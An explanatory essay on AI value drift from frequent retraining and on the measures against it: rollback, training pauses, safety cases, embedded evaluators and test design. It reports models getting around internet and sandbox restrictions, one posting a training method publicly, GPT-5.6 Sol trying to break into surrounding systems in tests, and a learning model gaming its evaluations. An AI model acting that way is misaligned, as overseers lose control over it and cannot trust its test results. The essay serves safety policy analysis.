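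Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic intends to keep central logs of all critical AI development activity, a state it calls "eyes on everything". AI systems would search the logs for security threats, worrying behaviour by people or models, and training data that conflicts with the company's published principles for Claude. This could reveal a cause of value drift before the drift appears in the retrained model. The logs would also help staff trace a later problem to the update that caused it. Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public goals that it will grade itself against, not as hard commitments.

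### Returning to an earlier version

Rollback means replacing the current model with an earlier one. It can shorten the time people spend using a model that has drifted, but it doesn't prevent drift. The developer loses any improvements made since the earlier version, and has to keep old weights and harnesses ready to use.

If one of 26 weekly updates introduced a fault that remained in every later version, the developer could find that update with about five tests. The developer would test the middle version, discard the half that couldn't contain the faulty update, and repeat. This wouldn't work for gradual drift, because no single update is responsible. The developer would have to choose between an old version with little drift and a newer one with more improvements.

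OpenAI hopes to keep some of its work on GPT-6.1 Astra by using the same base model for further reinforcement learning, according to a *Wall Street Journal* passage quoted by thezvi. This takes training back to an earlier stage without starting over. It should help if the problem came from the later training, but not if it was already in the base model.

Restoring an old model also doesn't remove the faulty model's influence on other models. If the faulty version wrote training data or graded answers, its successors may have learned to repeat its mistakes. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI wants its training process to identify every such use so that staff can remove the effects.

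Taking a model out of use can't undo everything it has done. During an internal evaluation, OpenAI's long-running model found a way around its restrictions and posted a method for training small language models on a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but several people had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 later saw the submission during a test and also built on it. Nobody was hurt, but withdrawing the model couldn't make the method private again.

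### Pausing until evaluation catches up

A pause in retraining gives evaluators time to examine a version before another replaces it. In the weekly schedule, a two-week pause would be long enough for a short evaluation and would mean skipping two updates.

OpenAI paused parts of its work several times in 2026. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August, and some smaller experimental runs for longer. In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got past its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

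Anthropic told reporters in August that it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web. On 30 November it announced that it was postponing its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and that the company will extend it if safety progress is unsatisfactory. Amodei attributed the decision to a higher safety standard rather than a particular incident. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continues, which will make up for some of the lost time.

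These pauses are weak evidence about how well a pause limits drift. Both companies spent much of the time improving security, monitoring and training methods, which is useful but doesn't bring full evaluations up to date. OpenAI did continue smaller training runs and evaluations to study its models' behaviour before restarting the large run. For a pause to reduce the number of unexamined versions, the developer has to name the version that evaluators will examine and wait for their results before resuming training.

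The financial cost is hard to estimate. OpenAI said the new security requirements had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) estimated that investigating the Hugging Face incident alone used $4 million to $15 million worth of computing. Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

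### Safety cases before training continues

A pause needs a condition for ending it, and OpenAI's September proposal for safety documentation supplies one. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" for AI and admits that making them as rigorous as they are in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

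*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, describes how the reviews should work. After the training team makes its case, someone else writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses, and the team has to answer it. The case then goes to senior staff, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority safety alert in time, the affected run pauses automatically. A new security flaw that undermines the case should trigger a plan to pause every run that depends on that case.

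These rules could reduce gradual drift because the training team has to defend the current model itself, not only its difference from the last one. They would be less effective if the team reused the same document every week and reviewers read only what had changed. After twenty-six small edits, the document's argument could still be based on an earlier model and no longer apply to the current one.

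OpenAI said in November that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements slow its releases. Its statement doesn't show how rigorous the safety cases are, and the September guidelines described a system that OpenAI was still putting into practice.

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues against making safety cases the main way to control the pace of AI development. Westover compares waiting for a dangerous model to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than expected. He also argues that nobody knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so reviewers under strong pressure to continue might approve weak arguments and legitimise dangerous development. I think this second objection is more serious, because a veto helps only if reviewers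 can recognise a bad argument and are willing to reject it.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators who work within a company can see models before release, without waiting for a published report. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic committed in September to giving such evaluators access similar to an employee's and has since begun working with them. He also wants the law to require such evaluators. The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in September, advocates similar steps across the industry.

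This should let outsiders examine a changed model sooner. But a small team couldn't fully evaluate 26 versions in six months, so it would still have to choose which ones to study. Its findings might also reach the public late or incomplete if the developer controls what the team can publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment.

### Frequent shallow tests or rare deep ones

Even with evaluators on site, a developer has to divide their time between many small tests and a few thorough ones. Suppose a full evaluation has a 90% chance of finding a certain fault, while a quick weekly test has a 10% chance. If the weekly results are independent, 26 quick tests have a 94% chance of finding the fault. The first detection comes after about ten weeks on average, so frequent testing would be better for this fault.

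The calculation fails if the quick test can't reveal the fault at all. OpenAI's long-running model needed an hour to find the weakness that let it post to the public website. A weekly 30-minute test would have missed it every time. Repeating the same prompts also makes the results less independent, so 26 tests may provide little more evidence than one.

Weekly tests therefore suit behaviour that appears quickly and that a computer can score, such as refusals. Long agent tasks and expert attempts to misuse a model need deeper evaluations. These suffer if frequent testing takes up staff time, as Anthropic found before 2024. A developer could spread the work by running a different part of its deep evaluation each week, but then no version would go through the whole evaluation.

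Limited use by employees can reveal problems that neither kind of test covers. OpenAI discovered its long-running model's behaviour this way, and concluded that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate everything a model will do. But this exposes real systems to a partly tested model, so it depends on good monitoring and the ability to stop quickly.

### Models that learn while in use

Most of these measures assume that the developer can identify a version and test it. A model that learns continually has no such version.

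A developer could save a copy of the weights every week and treat each copy as a version. This would make the 26-week schedule possible again, but the model might change considerably between copies. If every customer's model learned separately, the developer would also have thousands of different models to examine.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests four responses:

- Regulators could require a model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators examined, with automatic re-evaluation if it moves further.
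- Developers could keep detailed logs of what the model learned.
- They could separate the parts of a model that hold safety behaviour from the parts that learn.
- Regulators could replace one-time approval with continuous oversight.

None of these methods is fully developed. Separating a model's skills from its safety training would be especially useful, but current models store both in the same weights. A limit on the distance between versions needs a measure that reflects behaviour, since a small change to some weights could matter more than a large change to others.

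Under continuous evaluation, the model could also learn from the tests and get better at passing them without becoming safer. Testing a frozen copy would avoid this, because the copy wouldn't learn anything. But a frozen copy can't show how the live model will respond to what users teach it later.

The Initiative hopes that researchers will learn to monitor the internal features that produce safe behaviour. If they could identify, for example, 50 features involved in refusals, they could check those features after every batch of updates instead of running thousands of prompts. They might also see damage before the model starts complying with harmful requests. Current methods mostly describe a model whose weights don't change, so this kind of monitoring is a research goal and can't yet replace testing.

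### Whether developers should slow down

Slowing all iteration can leave a worse version in service, because updates also fix problems. In an OpenAI test with deliberately tempting targets, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of cases when it ran without production safeguards, and Astra never did. If those results reflect ordinary behaviour, keeping Sol in service for another six months would have left users less safe than replacing it with Astra.

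Slowing down alone also has a strategic disadvantage, according to Anthropic's safety policy. Amodei thinks stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might get ahead and people would lose the technology's benefits. He also thinks carefully built AI systems will be among the best defences against dangerous ones. On this view, better monitoring and faster repairs are more useful than fewer updates.

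The case for slowing retraining is that some evaluations can't be sped up to match it. A test of how a model behaves over two weeks takes about two weeks, and experts need time to understand any failures they find. If the developer produces a new version every week, it will make decisions about later versions before it has the results for earlier ones. Monitoring might detect the resulting harm, but the developer can't always undo it.

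Amodei accepts part of this case. He opposes a general pause but wants developers to slow down enough to manage the risks, with legal limits that apply to their competitors too. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" even when the company leads the industry on safety. So a modest delay may not satisfy people who think the race is too dangerous or people who think slowing down would lose it.

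Retraining less often won't reduce drift if each update becomes larger. In the weekly example, a developer that retrained once a month and lost four times as much per iteration would have about the same total loss after six months. The limit has to apply to the total change between full evaluations. A developer could let small repairs continue while delaying updates that add substantial capability, as long as it counts the repairs towards that total.
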